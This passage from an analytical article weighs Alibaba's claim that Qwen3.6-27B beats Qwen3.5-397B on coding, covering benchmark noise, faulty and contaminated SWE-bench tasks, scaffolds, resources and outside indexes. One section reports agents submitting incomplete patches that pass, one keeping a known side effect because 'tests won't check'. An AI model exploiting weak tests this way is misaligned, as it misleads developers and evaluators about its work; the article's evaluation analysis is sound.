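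More runs would reduce this part of the uncertainty. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs and detecting a gain of one point about 36. A standard formula reproduces both figures if single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

runs per model ≈ 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / gain)²

The 2.8 combines the usual 5 percent significance threshold with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. The formula squares the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Extra runs can show which model is better on those 500 tasks, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

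Alibaba says it averaged five runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SkillsBench, but it doesn't say how many runs it used for SWE-bench. The Verified scores are consistent with single runs. One run on 500 tasks can only produce a multiple of 0.2 percent, and all five open models in the table have such a score, whereas averages would often fall in between. On Multilingual, however, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 67.2, which a single run on 300 tasks can't produce. Even if Alibaba did average five runs on Verified, run-to-run variation alone would give the lead a standard error of about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the lead.

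Alibaba's published score for Qwen3.5-27B on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72.4 percent in the model's earlier card to 75.0 in the April table, a gain of 13 tasks without any new training. That change is more than twice Qwen3.6-27B's lead over the 397B model, and Alibaba doesn't explain it. It could come from ordinary variation, or from a revised scaffold that happened to suit the 27B design, since the 397B model's score moved by only 0.2 points over the same period.

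### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

More runs can't help if the tasks are flawed. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 for two reasons.

The first was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Most often, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In one task from the Python tool Pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working solution that uses any other function name fails. Other tests cover too much. One pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, resolved three issues, but the task describes only one of them and the tests check all three.

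The second reason was contamination, meaning that the test material was in a model's training data. The projects in SWE-bench are public and popular, so any large model has likely been trained on their repairs. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns per task. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of it, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that is not in the issue but appears in the release notes of a later version of the software.

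If 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score is about 83.6 percent. The leaderboard site CodeSOTA lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9 percent in April 2026, which would mean it passed at least 50 of the faulty tasks. Strong models may guess some of the hidden requirements, but they probably remember others from training.

OpenAI didn't test any Qwen models, so how much of the benchmark they have memorized is unknown. Contamination could have favored either model. Qwen3.6-27B is newer and may have been trained on more material related to the benchmark. The 397B model can store more and does better on Alibaba's knowledge tests, so it may have memorized more old fixes. If Qwen3.6-27B had memorized five more fixes than the 397B model, that would account for its whole lead on SWE-bench Verified. Benchmarks that use tasks newer than the models avoid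 this problem.

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice on July 8 (Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026). By then, the best scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of all the tasks were broken. The Decoder gives an example from a library catalogue project, where the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

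OpenAI found less contamination on Pro than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. This makes the 27B model's 2.6-point lead on Pro somewhat more credible than its lead on Verified. Alibaba had also corrected some tasks three months before OpenAI's audit, but without a list of the corrections, we can't tell whether they covered most of the 200 or more broken tasks or only a handful.

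Faulty tasks don't necessarily favour either model. A task that neither can solve lowers both scores by the same proportion, which shrinks the gap between them. On Verified, removing 82 such tasks would turn a lead of 1.0 points into one of 1.2. A task that a model can pass only by guessing a name adds noise to the scores, but if one model remembers the name, the task favours that model.

### Patches that pass without being right

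Tests can also be too lenient. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the agent review flagged 4.1 percent of the tasks for tests that check too little of the requested feature, and the engineers flagged 9.4 percent. An incomplete repair can therefore pass in between 30 and 69 tasks, while the 27B model's lead on Pro is only 19 tasks.

Wang and colleagues found two examples in their own runs, both from the web browser qutebrowser. Qwen3.8-27B left a new feature switched off by default because it had concluded that the requirements didn't ask for more. The patch passed because the benchmark's software doesn't run the only test of the missing behaviour. In another task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept a known side effect in its code, reasoning correctly that "tests won't check". Wang and colleagues don't estimate how common such patches are, and neither example involves Qwen3.6-27B. But the resolve rate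 counts such patches as successes, so it overstates how much of the work a developer could accept without changes.

All-or-nothing scoring also hides partial success. Wang and colleagues looked for mistaken beliefs behind Qwen3.6-27B's 56 failures, such as a wrong idea of how existing code behaves, and traced 32 to at least one. They then replayed the runs and corrected these beliefs one at a time, just before the model submitted its work. The model fixed the related defect in 41 of 47 cases, but only six of the corrected patches passed all the tests. A patch can therefore improve without raising the score, and two models with the same resolve rate may leave a developer with different amounts of repair work.

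### The report of 90.0 percent

The highest published score for Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified is 90.0 percent, reported by an independent researcher with the username mrguo6221 in a discussion on Qwen's Hugging Face page. The researcher used Qwen3.6-27B-FP8, Alibaba's own 8-bit quantized version, and did no further training, so any improvement over the 77.2 percent Alibaba reported must come from the software around the model, the scoring or chance.

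The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding program. A proxy, a program of about 47,000 lines, translated messages between Claude Code and the model. In a strict count with one attempt per task, the model solved 440 tasks, or 88.0 percent. The researcher then reran 13 tasks in which the software had crashed, adding six successes, and rescored four tasks whose tests needed to reach a live website, adding four more. Both steps are reasonable and openly reported, but they could only raise the score, so 88.0 percent is the better figure to compare with other results.

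The post also gives the same model's results in other programs. Together with Alibaba's score, they show how much one model's results can vary.

| Setup for Qwen3.6-27B | Strict score | With retries and rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 67.8 (count not specified) | – |
| Alibaba's internal scaffold | 77.2 (count not specified) | – |
| Qwen Code with the proxy | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| Claude Code with the proxy | 88.0 | 90.0 |

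The researcher swapped Claude Code for Qwen Code, Alibaba's equivalent, to answer the suspicion that the setup exploited specific tasks. The swap shows that the result doesn't depend on Claude Code, but it could still depend on the proxy, which both runs used. A proxy can rewrite prompts, add instructions or repeat failed requests. This one is closed-source, and the researcher offers the code only to SWE-bench's official reviewers. The patches and test reports are public, so others can confirm that the patches pass, but they can't see everything that helped produce them.

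The work took three months, and the post mentions no separate set of tasks for development. If the researcher improved the proxy while watching its results on the same 500 tasks, some of the gain may not carry over to other code. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the tasks are faulty and only about 418 are sound, so even the strict count of 440 would include at least 22 that OpenAI's reviewers judged extremely difficult or impossible. The model could have solved some of these from memory, by lucky guesses or with help from the proxy. The post compares its result with a public record of 79.2 percent, but CodeSOTA's list already had several scores above that in April.

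Even with a generous discount for all this, the scaffold affects the score far more than the choice between the two Qwen models does. The strict scores with the proxy are 18 to 20 points above the mini-swe-agent score. The scores with Claude Code and Qwen Code differ by 2.6 points, more than twice the lead Alibaba reported on Verified. The post includes no run of the 397B model, and comparing 90.0 with that model's 76.2 would be a mistake because a program that adds 20 points to one model's score might add as much to the other's.

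## Checking Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the other agent benchmarks

The three SWE-bench leads could easily be due to chance, so the case for "surpassing" depends on the other seven rows of Alibaba's coding table. Some of those leads are much larger, but they come from benchmarks with fewer tasks. Several of these benchmarks involve little programming, and Alibaba built two of them.

### A Terminal-Bench task from start to finish

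Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether an agent can complete a job from a command line. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the project, and nearly 100 developers contributed. The benchmark came out in November 2025 with 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, security and data science. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a Docker container (an isolated software environment), a set of tests and a reference solution.

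In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in a dataset depend on one another. The evaluation program starts the container and gives the agent the instruction. Alibaba ran its agents in Terminus-2, the scaffold that comes with the benchmark. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Terminus-2 as a loop that sends the model's keystrokes to a terminal session, which stays open throughout the task.

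Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes two ways models approach bn-fit-modify. Some start by installing the usual Python data science packages, which takes a lot of memory. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. When the agent finishes, the evaluation program tests the result left in the container, so either approach can earn the point.

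### A lead of six tasks

Qwen3.6-27B scores 59.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scores 52.5, a lead of about six tasks. The older Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.6. With only 89 tasks, the standard error of the lead is 7.4 points, using the same formula as for SWE-bench. The lead is 0.9 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 36 percent of the time.

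Variation between runs is a smaller problem than the choice of tasks, because Alibaba's five runs give each model 445 attempts. On these 89 tasks, this variation would give the lead a standard error of at most 3.3 points, so the lead is at least twice its standard error. If both models had five runs under the same conditions, the 27B model is very likely better at these tasks, but it is much less certain that it would also be better at another 89 of the same kind.

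### What the computing resources are worth

Alibaba allowed three hours, 32 processors and 48 GB of memory. It also let the models write up to 80,000 tokens in one reply, with a context window of 256,000 tokens. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has separate recommended processor and memory limits for each task, so a single allowance for every task differs from those limits on some of them.

To measure how much such a departure can matter, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits, keeping the scaffold and the tasks the same. Under the strictest limit, the system shut down any container that exceeded the recommended resources, even for a moment. The loosest setting had no cap, and the score there was 6 points higher than under the strictest.

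Most of the gain came above three times the recommended resources. Between one and three times, the rate of container crashes fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed were not heading for a correct solution anyway. Above three times, the score rose by almost 4 points, while the crash rate fell by only another 1.6 percentage points. The extra memory let agents succeed with approaches that had been impossible before, such as the heavy installation in bn-fit-modify.

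Alibaba's 48 GB is more than three times the recommended memory for any task that specifies less than 16 GB, and its 32 processors are more than three times the recommendation for any task that specifies ten or fewer. Most tasks probably meet both conditions. Alibaba's setup is therefore closer to Anthropic's uncapped one, and its scores are probably a few points higher than the same models would get under strict limits. (Anthropic tested the effect rigorously only on its own models.)

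Time limits can matter even more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that switching an OpenAI model from Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to Terminus-2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points on the revised version of the benchmark. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the drop came mostly from agents running out of time. A model that reasons at length is especially likely to run out of time. At 50 tokens per second, a single reply of 80,000 tokens takes about 27 minutes. Three hours is a sensible limit for measuring ability, but a user who stops the agent after 20 minutes should expect a lower success rate than 59.3 percent.

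Generous limits don't make the comparison unfair if both models had them. Alibaba lists one set of conditions for the whole row but doesn't say whether it reran the older models, and there is reason to suspect that it didn't rerun the 397B model. That model's score of 52.5 is the same one Alibaba published in February. Five complete runs also can't produce 52.5, since 233 successes in 445 attempts round to 52.4 percent and 234 round to 52.6. Every other score in the row is possible with five complete runs. For instance, 264 successes give 59.3.

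Alibaba may have left out a few attempts that crashed. But if it copied the score from February, the test conditions may have been different then. Anthropic's measurement suggests that testing the 397B model under strict limits and the 27B model under generous ones could by itself produce a 6-point difference, which is nearly the whole lead.

SWE-bench is less sensitive to resources. When Anthropic varied the memory on 227 of its problems, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. That difference is still larger than the 27B model's one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba gives no memory limit for its SWE-bench Verified results. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their setups.

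### Repairs to Terminal-Bench since April

Two weeks after Alibaba's release, the benchmark's maintainers replaced version 2.0 with 2.1. The release notes from Terminal-Bench (2026) list problems in 28 of the 89 tasks, although 26 tasks were modified according to the dataset's page on Harbor, the platform that hosts it. Nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had changed. Eight had resource limits too tight for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, the query-optimize task asked for a database query in the PostgreSQL dialect, but its tests required the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

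Scores rose by as much as 12 points on the repaired version, but the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues compared stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Faulty tasks are unlikely to have created the 27B model's lead, although a correlation across agents of very different strength can't rule out that two with similar scores changed places. Alibaba's large resource allowance may also have avoided some of the eight resource problems before the maintainers fixed them.

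Submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.1 must keep its time and resource limits, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal Bench*. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours. The maintainers set its processor and memory limits with Anthropic's method, which starts by running the tasks with far more of both than they need. They now consider any change in an agent's resources a reason to rerun the models. By that rule, a February score for the 397B model would be comparable with an April score for the 27B model only if both runs used identical resources.

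Both Qwen models are well behind the current leaders. On version 2.1, GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4 percent in September, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers routinely do, so all of these scores may be a limited guide to everyday work.

### SkillsBench: the largest lead

On SkillsBench, the 27B model leads 48.2 to 30.0. The benchmark tests how well agents use Skills, which are folders of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. The company BenchFlow led the work with a large group of academics and volunteers. Li, Liu and colleagues selected 87 tasks from 400 submissions (*SkillsBench*, 2026). Each task has a container, a fixed set of tests, and an instruction that never specifies which Skill to use. Only 16 of the 87 tasks are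 software engineering, and the others come from fields such as natural science, finance and office work, so SkillsBench is only loosely a coding benchmark.

Alibaba used OpenCode, a coding-agent program, to run 78 tasks that don't depend on outside online services, and averaged the scores from five runs. The scores correspond to 188 and 117 successes in 390 attempts each. The lead of 18.2 points is 2.4 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time if the models were equally good. Among the leads in the coding table whose standard errors can be estimated, this is the only one that passes the usual threshold of 1.96.

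So the lead is probably real, but it's unclear which abilities it reflects. Li and colleagues ran every task with and without Skills. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, Skills raised the average score from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, a gain of 16.6 points, almost as large as the 27B model's lead. Alibaba doesn't say whether its agents had the Skills. If they did, the score reflects both how well a model does the task and how well it finds and follows a Skill.

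Models differ greatly in how well they follow Skills. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) measured this on about 1,000 tasks in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100, while Qwen3-Coder-Next, one of Alibaba's coding models, scored between 57 and 60. A model could therefore improve a lot on SkillsBench by learning to use Skills, without becoming a much better programmer.

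The 48.2 looks stranger next to the other Qwen scores in the row. The two Qwen3.5 models scored 27.2 and 30.0, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is from the same generation as the 27B model, scored only 28.7. Alibaba may have trained the 27B model on this kind of work and not the 35B-A3B, or the other three models may have had trouble loading the Skills in OpenCode. In the second case, the lead would come more from the setup than from the models. The scaffold certainly affects scores on this benchmark. Li and colleagues measured 60.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Skills in Google's own command-line program and 52.8 percent in OpenHands, an open-source alternative.

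Alibaba's scores can't be compared with those of Li and colleagues because Alibaba doesn't list its 78 tasks or name the version they came from. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compares an earlier set of 86 tasks with the current 87 and finds only 79 in common, some of which had changed.

### NL2Repo: building a library from a document

NL2Repo is the closest of these benchmarks to ordinary software development. The agent starts with an empty folder and a written description of a Python library, and has to write the whole library. The descriptions average about 18,800 tokens. ByteDance's Seed research group and several partners built the benchmark from 104 open-source libraries (*NL2Repo-Bench*, 2025). Each task's score is the share of the original library's tests that the new code passes, so NL2Repo gives partial credit, unlike SWE-bench.

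The 27B model scored 36.2 and the 397B model 32.2. Neither score means that the model completed about a third of the libraries. In the original tests, the best setup scored 40.2, and no model got more than five of the 104 libraries to pass every test. (Newer models do much better. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3.)

The standard error of the four-point lead is at most 6.6 points. It would be smaller if most libraries came out partly right, but Alibaba doesn't publish the results for each library. The lead is therefore at least 0.6 standard errors, and probably not enough to rule out chance.

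The scaffold seems to matter less on NL2Repo than on the other benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2 and 40.2 in three scaffolds. How long the model keeps working matters more. *NL2Repo-Bench* reports that an older Qwen reasoning model with 235 billion parameters declared its work finished too early on 49 percent of the tasks and scored only 13.8. Some of Qwen3.6-27B's lead could come from working longer before it stops, which is useful to a developer but isn't the same as writing better code.

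Alibaba ran the models in Claude Code and allowed 900 turns. In a footnote, it applies these settings to "others", so it must have tested at least one unnamed model differently or taken that model's score from elsewhere.

### Claw-Eval: a small lead on average and a large one on consistency

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the University of Hong Kong, mainly tests office and assistant work. Its 300 tasks include coordinating several online services, answering questions about videos and advising a simulated client. Only 27 are in the code category, which covers web pages, animations and video editing.

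Each attempt gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

Completion is how much of the task the agent did, and robustness is how well it recovered from errors the testers introduced on purpose. The weights α and β add to one. The safety score multiplies everything else, so an agent that takes a forbidden action gets zero for the whole task. Some of the marks come from fixed checks and others from a language model judge. An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.75.

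Every task gets three attempts. The average score is the mean over all attempts, and Pass^3 is the share of tasks on which all three pass. The 27B model leads narrowly on the average score, 72.4 to 70.7, but by much more on Pass^3, 60.6 to 48.1. The 27B model may therefore be more consistent, which would help anyone who leaves an agent to work alone.

But Pass^3 also magnifies differences. If a model had the same chance of passing every task and its attempts were independent, a Pass^3 of 60.6 percent would mean that it passes about 85 percent of single attempts, and 48.1 percent would mean about 78 percent. A 12.5-point gap in Pass^3 would then come from a difference of about 6 points in the single-attempt pass rate.

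Alibaba gives no settings for Claw-Eval, but the scores indicate that it used 104 tasks. All six Pass^3 scores in the row correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 104, with 63 for the 27B model and 50 for the 397B model. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a 104-task set with only 68 different scenarios, 36 of which appear in two languages. If Alibaba used the same set, many of the 13 tasks in the 27B model's lead may be pairs that repeat one scenario in two languages. The lead is 1.8 standard errors if the 104 tasks are independent and 1.5 if only the 68 scenarios are.

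Ye and colleagues also tested the 397B model themselves. On 199 tasks without images or video, they measured an average of 74.2 and a Pass^3 of 56.8, while Alibaba reported 70.7 and 48.1. Both results could be right, because the tasks were different and the settings probably were too. But the 397B model's Pass^3 differed by 8.7 points between the two tests, so the 27B model's 12.5-point lead under a single set of undisclosed conditions is weaker evidence than it appears.

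### Alibaba's own benchmarks

QwenClawBench covers similar work to Claw-Eval. Qwen publishes a leaderboard for it with 100 tasks in eight domains. Automated checks grade some tasks, a Claude model judges others, and the rest combine the two. In a combined task, the judge's marks count only if the agent scores at least 75 percent on the automated checks. With weights of 0.6 for the checks and 0.4 for the judge, an agent that gets 90 percent on the checks and 85 from the judge scores 88. An agent that gets 70 percent on the checks scores 42, even if the judge gives it 95.

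The 27B model leads the 397B model by 53.4 to 51.8, but on 100 tasks a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Five of the six models in Alibaba's table, including the older 27B model and Claude Opus 4.5, score within the same 1.6-point range.

QwenWebBench is harder to assess because Alibaba keeps it internal. It tests models in English and Chinese on front-end code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. Its seven categories include web design, games, data visualization and 3D graphics. A judge model that can process images assesses both the code and the appearance of the rendered page.

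Alibaba Cloud calls its chess-style rating method "BT/Elo", which refers to the Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale. The method gives every model a rating such that the gap between two ratings, d, predicts how often one beats the other:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula gives 0.85 for the 301-point gap between 1487 and 1186, so the judge should prefer the 27B model's page about 17 times out of 20. This assumes the usual scale, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, but Alibaba doesn't confirm that it used it.

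An 85 percent win rate is a big lead, possibly the biggest in the table, but it measures only how often the judge prefers one model's page, not how much better that page is or whether it works. Alibaba doesn't name the judge or publish the number of comparisons, so the rating has no known margin of error. If the judge is a Qwen model, it may favour the style of other Qwen models, and it could favour the newest most if Alibaba used a similar judge to reward good pages in training. There is no evidence that Alibaba did this, and outsiders can't check.

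### Ranking the leads

The table lists the seven leads by size, with QwenWebBench last because it uses a different scale. The standard errors are calculated as if the two models' results were independent. A paired analysis would probably make every lead look somewhat stronger. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the Terminal-Bench lead would rise from 0.9 to 1.3 standard errors and the SkillsBench lead from 2.4 to 3.3.

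| Benchmark | Lead of the 27B model | Lead in standard errors | Who built the test | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 18.2 points | 2.4 | BenchFlow and others | Fixed tests |
| Claw-Eval, Pass^3 | 12.5 points | 1.5 to 1.8 | Two universities | Fixed checks and a judge model |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6.8 points | 0.9 | Stanford, Laude Institute and others | Fixed tests |
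| NL2Repo | 4.0 points | At least 0.6 | ByteDance Seed and others | Fixed tests |
| Claw-Eval, average | 1.7 points | At least 0.3 | Two universities | Fixed checks and a judge model |
| QwenClawBench | 1.6 points | At least 0.2 | Alibaba | Fixed checks and a judge model |
| QwenWebBench | 301 rating points | Unknown | Alibaba | A judge model |

Among these benchmarks, Qwen3.6-27B's lead on SkillsBench is the largest and the least likely to be due to chance. Alibaba didn't control the original tasks or the tests, but it did choose the subset. Because information about Skills is missing, we can't tell whether the lead has much to do with programming. The Pass^3 lead on Claw-Eval is the next least likely to be due to chance, but most of that benchmark isn't programming either.

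The 27B model's lead on Terminal-Bench is more likely to be due to chance than its lead on either of those benchmarks, but it is better evidence about coding agents. The tasks and scaffold are public, and Alibaba published the time limit, the hardware and the number of runs. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore run the 397B model under the same conditions, which would also show whether the 52.5 is an old score. Nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for QwenWebBench, so the 301-point lead there deserves the least weight despite its size.

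## Comparing the claim with tests run outside Alibaba

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, has tested both Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. In its spring 2026 results, the 397B model scores higher on coding, the opposite of Alibaba's table, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. On the company's overall index, which covers much more than coding, the 27B model matches or beats the 397B model when both reason before answering.

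According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts and scores the answers in the same way. For models that reason before answering, it sets the temperature to 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. It combines the results into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. Version 4.0, in use from January to June 2026, gave coding a quarter of the weight and based that part on two tests, Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode.

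### The scores from spring 2026

Both Qwen models can write out their reasoning first or answer directly, and Artificial Analysis scores the two modes separately.

| Version 4.0 period | 27B, reasoning | 397B, reasoning | 27B, no reasoning | 397B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 45.8 | 45 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Coding index | 36.5 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 37.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 34.8 | 40.9 | 21.2 | 35.6 |
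| SciCode | 39.8 | 42 | 37.3 | 41.1 |

Artificial Analysis published the 397B model's index score of 45 on February 17. The other figures come from websites that republish Artificial Analysis's data. Design for Online's *Qwen* lists the 27B model's scores with reasoning, and Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 27B (Non-reasoning)* lists its scores without reasoning. LLMBase's *Kimi K2 0905 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B (Reasoning)* gives the 397B model's coding index as 41.3. Doubleword, which served the 397B model to customers until October 30, gives the model's SciCode score as 42.

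The 397B model's Terminal-Bench Hard score of 40.9 percent is an inference, because LLMBase's page gives the figure without a label. In all three of Design for Online's listings, the coding index equals two-thirds of the Terminal-Bench Hard score plus one-third of the SciCode score. For the 27B model with reasoning, this gives an index of (2 × 34.8 + 39.8) / 3, or 36.5. The same rule gives the 397B model about 41 on Terminal-Bench Hard, given its coding index of 41.3 and SciCode score of 42, which fits LLMBase's figure. Doubleword lists 39 percent instead, or two or three fewer successes in 132 attempts, but the 397B model leads with either figure.

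Design for Online lists an index score of 40.1 for the 397B model without saying whether the model used reasoning. It almost certainly did not, because the same listing shows 51.6 percent on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and 86.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With reasoning, the model scores 79 and 89 percent on those tests. Comparing 40.1 with the 27B model's 45.8, which was measured with reasoning, would give the smaller model a misleading lead of almost six points. When both models use reasoning, the 27B model leads by less than a point, 45.8 to 45, and when neither does, the 397B model leads 40.1 to 37.1.

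Terminal-Bench Hard consists of 44 difficult tasks from an earlier edition of Terminal-Bench, such as installing Windows XP, modernizing a COBOL program and writing an interpreter for MIPS machine code. Artificial Analysis ran each task three times in Terminus-2, the scaffold that Alibaba used for Terminal-Bench 2.0. With reasoning enabled, the 27B model succeeded in 46 of 132 attempts and the 397B model in 54. Because there are only 44 tasks, the standard error of the difference could be as much as 10.3 points, which would make the larger model's 6.1-point lead only 0.6 standard errors.

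In SciCode, the model writes Python code in a single reply, so it is not an agent test. Each prompt contains a scientific problem, background written by a scientist and the next step to code. The 397B model leads by about two points.

If coding makes up a quarter of the index, a coding deficit of 4.8 points should lower the 27B model's index score by about 1.2 points. It still scored slightly higher than the 397B model, so it must have gained about two points on the other tests. One possible source is a lower hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of cases in which a model answers a question when it should have admitted that it didn't know. In February, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 88 percent for the 397B model and called it high for a leading open-weight model. However, the difference in index scores is tiny, and Design for Online described the 27B model's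 April figures as preliminary.

Turning reasoning off weakens the smaller model much more than the larger one. The 27B model's Terminal-Bench Hard score falls by 13.6 points, from 46 successes to 28, while the 397B model's falls by 5.3, from 54 to 47. Without reasoning, the larger model leads on this test by 14.4 points, or at least 1.5 standard errors. On both coding tests, the 397B model without reasoning does about as well as the 27B model with reasoning. A user who turns reasoning off to get faster answers therefore has more reason to prefer the 397B model than Alibaba's table suggests.

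### How far the two Terminal-Bench results conflict

The 27B model leads by 6.8 points in Alibaba's Terminal-Bench 2.0 results and trails by 6.1 on Terminal-Bench Hard. Both tests are small, so the 12.9-point gap between these results has a standard error of about 12.7 points and could easily arise by chance even if the true lead were the same on both tests. An average that gives more weight to the larger test puts the 27B model ahead by 2.4 points, with a standard error of 6.0. These calculations are rough because they treat the two sets of tasks as separate samples and ignore the different test conditions, but they show that the two results are compatible and don't settle which model is better.

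Artificial Analysis set tighter limits than Alibaba. On Terminal-Bench Hard, it stopped an agent after 100 steps, two hours, or a million total input tokens. The token total rises quickly because an agent normally resends its whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the total passes a million at the 32nd step. Alibaba allowed three hours and mentions no token cap, so a model that succeeds by working for a long time would do better in Alibaba's setup. However, Artificial Analysis says that its limits mainly stop models stuck in unsuccessful loops, and that it saw no consistent effect on performance.

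Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the small mixture-of-experts model from the same generation as Qwen3.6-27B. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, it scores 34.8 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, the same as the 27B model. Alibaba's table, however, has the 27B model ahead by 59.3 to 51.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A simpler explanation than a difference in test conditions is that Terminal-Bench Hard's 44 tasks are too few to separate models of similar strength, though Alibaba's conditions may have suited the 27B model especially well. If so few tasks can't separate similar models, Terminal-Bench Hard is also weaker evidence that the 397B model is better.

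### Why scores from different index versions don't mix

Artificial Analysis changes its index every few months, and the same model can have very different scores in different versions.

| Index version | In use | Coding tests | 27B, reasoning | 397B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode | 45.8 | 45 |
| 4.1.1 | August to September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, SciCode | 38 | 34 |
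| 4.3.2 | September to October 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, SciCode | – | 21 at most |

The scores for version 4.1.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* and its page on the 397B model. For version 4.3.2, its *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B* gives 21 as the 397B model's best score in either mode. That score is lower because the version changed, not because the model had become worse since February. The score of Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, also fell between the two versions, from 63 to 51.

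Artificial Analysis (2026) made its tests harder in June. It replaced Terminal-Bench Hard with Terminal-Bench 2.1, and a telecom customer-service test with a banking one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 95.3 percent on the telecom test and 9.3 percent on the banking test. The company also dropped IFBench, on which the leading models' scores had become too close to tell apart. The 397B model with reasoning beats the 27B model by about 11 points on IFBench, so dropping it probably helped the 27B model's relative position.

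Even a minor update, version 4.1.1, raised scores slightly because of better grading, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Version 5.0, from October, dropped SciCode and added FrontierCode 2.0, which uses tests and a judge model to grade changes to open-source projects. Because of such updates, Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language models, stores the date and index version with each set of scores.

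Comparing scores from different versions can put either model ahead. The 27B model's 45.8 on version 4.0 is about 12 points above the 397B model's 34 on version 4.1.1, while the 397B model's 45 on version 4.0 is seven points above the 27B model's 38 on version 4.1.1.

### What the newer index adds

In version 4.1.1, the 27B model leads by four points with reasoning, a clearer lead than in version 4.0, but trails 31 to 33 without it. Turning reasoning off lowers the 27B model's score by seven points and the 397B model's by only one, so the smaller model depends more on reasoning, as it did in version 4.0.

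The four-point lead is weak evidence about coding, because the coding tests Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode make up only 16 and 8 percent of the index. A lead on Terminal-Bench as large as the 6.8 points Alibaba reported would add only about 1.1 points to the index, so most of the four-point lead probably comes from tests of other work. The largest of these is GDPval-AA, which makes up 20 percent of the index and covers professional tasks such as preparing presentations.

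On the same index, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 48 with reasoning at its highest effort setting and 37 without reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B needs reasoning to reach 38, which puts it about level with Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning and well behind Sonnet 4.6 at its highest effort setting.

### Outside scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0

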